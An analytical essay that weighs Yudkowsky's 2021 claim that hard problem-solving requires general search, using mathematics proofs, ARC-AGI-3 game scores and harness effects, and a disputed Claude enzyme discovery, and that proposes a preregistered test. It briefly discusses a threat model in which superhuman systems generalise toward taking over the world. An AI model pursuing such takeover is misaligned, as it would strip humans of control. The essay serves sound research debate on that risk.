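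Choosing an experiment fits his description of search. Here x is an experimental set-up, f(x) is the result expected under each hypothesis, and s is high if those results differ. Suppose the plants in a greenhouse are dying, and a fungus and overwatering are equally likely causes. Spots would appear on the leaves with probability 0.9 if the cause is the fungus and 0.8 if it is overwatering, so finding spots raises the probability of the fungus from 50% to only 53%. If the scientist moves some plants to dry soil, they will keep dying with probability 0.9 if the cause is the fungus and 0.1 if it is overwatering. If they do, the probability of the fungus rises to 90%. The scientist has to see that the second experiment is better before doing either.

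A theorem-prover doesn't face this choice, because it works with fixed rules and a checker can reliably determine whether each attempted formal proof is valid. Yudkowsky thought that systems that became sufficiently superhuman at almost any task would tend to generalise to taking over the world, but that with theorem proving this would plausibly happen more slowly and at higher levels of skill.

He also considered science in which an AI only interprets data it had no part in collecting, such as records from a particle collider that people built and ran. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

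Ngo doubted there were such clear steps. He thought modelling the real world was a matter of degree, since some physics equations barely differ from mathematics problems, and that a scientist needs much less reasoning about causes than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than what it takes to do any at all. For someone in the 16th century, making one mRNA vaccine would be about as hard as making a hundred million. If Yudkowsky is right, a good test has to include at least some choice of experiments, so proving a theorem would not be enough. If Ngo is right, performance on hard mathematics should be weak evidence about performance in neighbouring sciences.

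The text therefore supports the argument against using mathematics. But Yudkowsky's concession covered only a formal prover, not a language model doing research mathematics.

### What a long proof requires

Yudkowsky's remark that people prove subtheorems on the way to theorems supports the opposite argument. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a short example. Given any list of primes, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, one multiplies them together and adds 1, which gives 211. No prime on the list divides 211, so its prime factors are missing from the list. Nothing about 2, 3, 5 and 7 suggests looking at 211, and the only reason to form it is its use in the next step.

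A long proof in an unfamiliar area may need dozens of steps like this, most of them useless on their own. A solver who finds them without trying every possibility must have some way of judging where a step will lead, which is what "consequentialism" means in the 2021 conversation.

This shows that the solver searches, but not that its method would work outside mathematics. A chess program will also give up its queen for a checkmate several moves later, and the shallow prover Yudkowsky imagined would make a sacrifice too if it led to a proof. A new proof is therefore better evidence of strong search than of general search.

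Mathematics would have a larger role if, as Yudkowsky suspected, it can't be separated from the ability to infer hidden causes. In that case, he said, the lesson would be "Whoops I guess you get science from math after all". This suggests that hard training in mathematics should make a system better at sciences it hasn't practised. To check this, one has to test the system that proved the theorem on one of those sciences.

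### Does excluding mathematics make the claim untestable?

Yudkowsky made the concession before language models had won anything, so his supporters aren't inventing an excuse after the fact. But they also have to accept that if a shallow method might have been enough to win olympiad medals or prove new theorems, those results are poor evidence for his claim as well as against it.

There is still a risk that every problem AI solves will be reclassified as one that doesn't need general intelligence, in which case a claim about "sufficiently hard" problems would never be tested. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that some people in 2008 had doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He had been confident that it could, but he admitted that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system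 well below human level in general intelligence, would make the breakthrough by 2021.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a similar case in their follow-up conversation. Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that AI could become far more powerful by improving its own design. Developers then got powerful systems mostly by using more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject matter, because something else happened first. Ngo objected that the argument depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it much less relevant. With that premise included, he said, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said one should learn to state such premises out loud.

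The claim about general search could likewise be true of some very hard problems but matter less than he thought, because systems without general search solve most of the problems people care about.

Yudkowsky complained that people heard his generalisations as if he were blaming capitalism for everything wrong with the world, a claim that its believers can extend to any case without predicting anything. He gave a nanosystem designer made only of shallow patterns as an example of a result that would surprise him. Such a system would count against his theory, but if the theory is right, running that test could be deadly.

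Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky later called this question a possible crux, because if the two tasks posed the same kinds of challenge, a successor to AlphaFold might do the design work safely. He was confident that they differed, but his immediate reply didn't list the differences. A list would make the claim much easier to test, because researchers could look for harmless tasks with the same features.

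Leaving out mathematics is therefore reasonable if the people who do so say, before the next results arrive, which other tasks would count.

### Games without instructions

Learning an unfamiliar domain is one candidate, and Yudkowsky linked it to generality. He also described an outward sign of search. A human placed in different environments gets food in each one, so something inside the human must be finding actions that lead to food, whatever the starting point.

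ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, applies a similar idea to abstract, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, certain squares lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. A player who suspects that a square shortens one of them can test that hypothesis by pressing the square and watching what happens.

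The games require only basic notions that people have without special training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that humans can solve all of them, and that about 500 members of the public helped set the human baseline. The best model scored 0.50% at release, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the same minimal interface that ARC Prize gives every company's model. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

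On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
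|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter neither proposes nor scores moves. If it did both, part of the credit for the extra 37 points would belong to the engineers who wrote that search, as with AlphaCode's million programs. The gain instead suggests that the search takes place in the model and that poor memory was holding it back. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would probably do badly at these games too.

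TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness more credit. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. That is true of the scores, but a model that remembers its plan doesn't have to work it out again at every move. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

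It's unclear which feature of the adapter helped. A model set to no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the conversation may have mattered more. The effort setting is also a poor measure of search, since Astra scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort on the Standard harness, a result ARC Prize doesn't explain.

The 62.7% score therefore probably understates how well Astra can learn a new game, because it also depends on how well the model takes notes. The 99.9% score is better evidence of Astra's ability, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra plays, because ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

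ARC Prize did learn something about the method from a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For each game it built its own tools, including models of the game, search algorithms and planners. In the maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody told Astra that it was in a maze, though maze-solving programs are textbook material. Building a suitable search for a domain after working out its rules is close to what general search means.

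Astra also needed little trial and error in the games themselves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to win, and a system that only tried moves until something worked would have needed them.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how loosely this skill and mathematics are connected. By OpenAI's account, the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that the model did so badly at the games. Retaining its reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the scores in OpenAI's own tests.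 With those settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The 7.8% score partly reflected a memory problem, so it doesn't by itself show that mathematical skill fails to carry over. But even a score three times as high is far below what people manage, so proving a famous theorem did not guarantee that the model would learn simple games well.

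After Astra's result, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported an even higher score using a rival harness and a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is the developers' own figure, and ARC Prize's two harnesses remain the better basis for comparison. If it is correct, either memory was limiting more than one company's models, or this harness did part of the solving.

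ARC-AGI-3 has limits as a test of domain novelty. Each game is new to the player, but the genre has been public since March, so a developer could train a model on the public games and imitations of them. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months could partly reflect such training. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore settle a question with one clean trial, while a biologist might need fifty. ARC Prize itself says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

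### The enzyme dispute

Biology has that complexity. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude made the discovery autonomously, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists asked it to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. They selected 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent concluded that it had found a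 new biological system and filed a report for people to review.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team next reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNA molecules there too. They haven't shown that the supposed enzyme works, or that it uses those molecules to make DNA, and nobody knows what the system does.

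In one respect this is a better test than a theorem, because no program can check whether a piece of DNA is "interesting". The agents therefore had to judge thousands of candidates without a reliable scorer. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that this use of judgement was a real shift from asking a model to analyse a dataset.

But the search is the intermediate kind of science that Yudkowsky described with his collider example. The agents interpreted data that people had collected and formed a hypothesis about the real world, but people ran the experiments. So far, those experiments confirm only that cells copy the repeats into RNA. They don't yet distinguish between explanations of what the system is for. The field also wasn't new to Claude. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, so looking for repeats beside an enzyme's gene is a known way to make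 a discovery.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin described the work as a needle-in-a-haystack search, which AI does well because it can quickly follow many unproductive paths. He also pointed out that four of the research paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Even a broad instruction from such people can contain a lot of guidance, since they chose the enzyme family and knew that similar families had produced useful tools.

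Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude for that research and given it drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model.

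Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He says information from his group may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports Anthropic's statement that it did not train the model on user transcripts, and finds no established evidence that the company used his work. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeats beside it.

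What we can conclude about search from this case depends on which explanation is right. If Mestre's drafts were in the training data, the agent may have recalled the pattern. If the scientists steered the agent, they did some of the search. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude rediscovered the system independently, and the fact that Mestre found it first doesn't weaken the evidence.

Anthropic could narrow this down by releasing the full instructions, the agents' records and the reports on all 20 finalists. An independent reviewer could then check whether Mestre's drafts and the agent's report share arbitrary details, such as an odd choice of boundaries for the repeats.

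### A test that either side could fail

Yudkowsky expected skill at hard problems to carry over to other fields, so a better test would measure whether training a system in one field improves its performance in others. Researchers could give one of two copies of a model much more training in research mathematics, then test both on unfamiliar games and on simulated laboratories where they must choose experiments.

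The tasks should date from after the training cutoff of both copies. The people who write them should also keep them out of commercial AI products, because Mestre's complaint, like Buckmaster's about Navier–Stokes, shows that an unpublished idea may not be private. The designers can invent new rules for games and simulations. For real science, they could use unreleased laboratory results.

Specialists should search the literature for earlier solutions to every problem, including those the models failed to solve, before they learn which ones the models solved. If they search only when a model succeeds, they will learn how many successes were rediscoveries, but not how many published solutions the model failed to find or reproduce.

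The researchers should publish every attempt, with its prompt, cost and outcome, and fix the number of attempts in advance. They should also keep the harness fixed and publish its code. It would help to run each model with and without retained memory, as ARC Prize did, and to test each memory feature separately.

Full reasoning records are harder to get, because companies hide some of the reasoning and the visible part may not reflect how the system reached its answer. An independent reviewer could read the hidden part under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could also change a rule halfway through a task. A solver that is searching should abandon a plan that no longer works and look for another, while one that has memorised a routine may keep repeating it. Neither method would show whether the system has aims of its own.

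Both sides should write down their predictions before the experiment begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary copy solves 30% of the new tasks. Someone who accepts the 2021 claim might predict that the copy with extra mathematics will solve 45%, while someone who expects shallow patterns might predict 32%. With 20 tasks, the measured difference between the copies would typically be off by about 15 points by chance, which is too much to tell which prediction was right. With 200 tasks, the typical error would fall to about 5 points. The researchers would also need several pairs of models, because the claim is about what training usually finds first.

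The predictions must include what would count as failure. Yudkowsky's supporters would have to agree beforehand that research mathematics is hard enough for the claim to apply, or name a harder kind of training that is. Otherwise, they could dismiss a poor result because the training was too easy. Those who expect models to learn shallow patterns would have to say how different the new tasks must be before success counts as more than recombination, or they could dismiss a good result because the tasks were too familiar.
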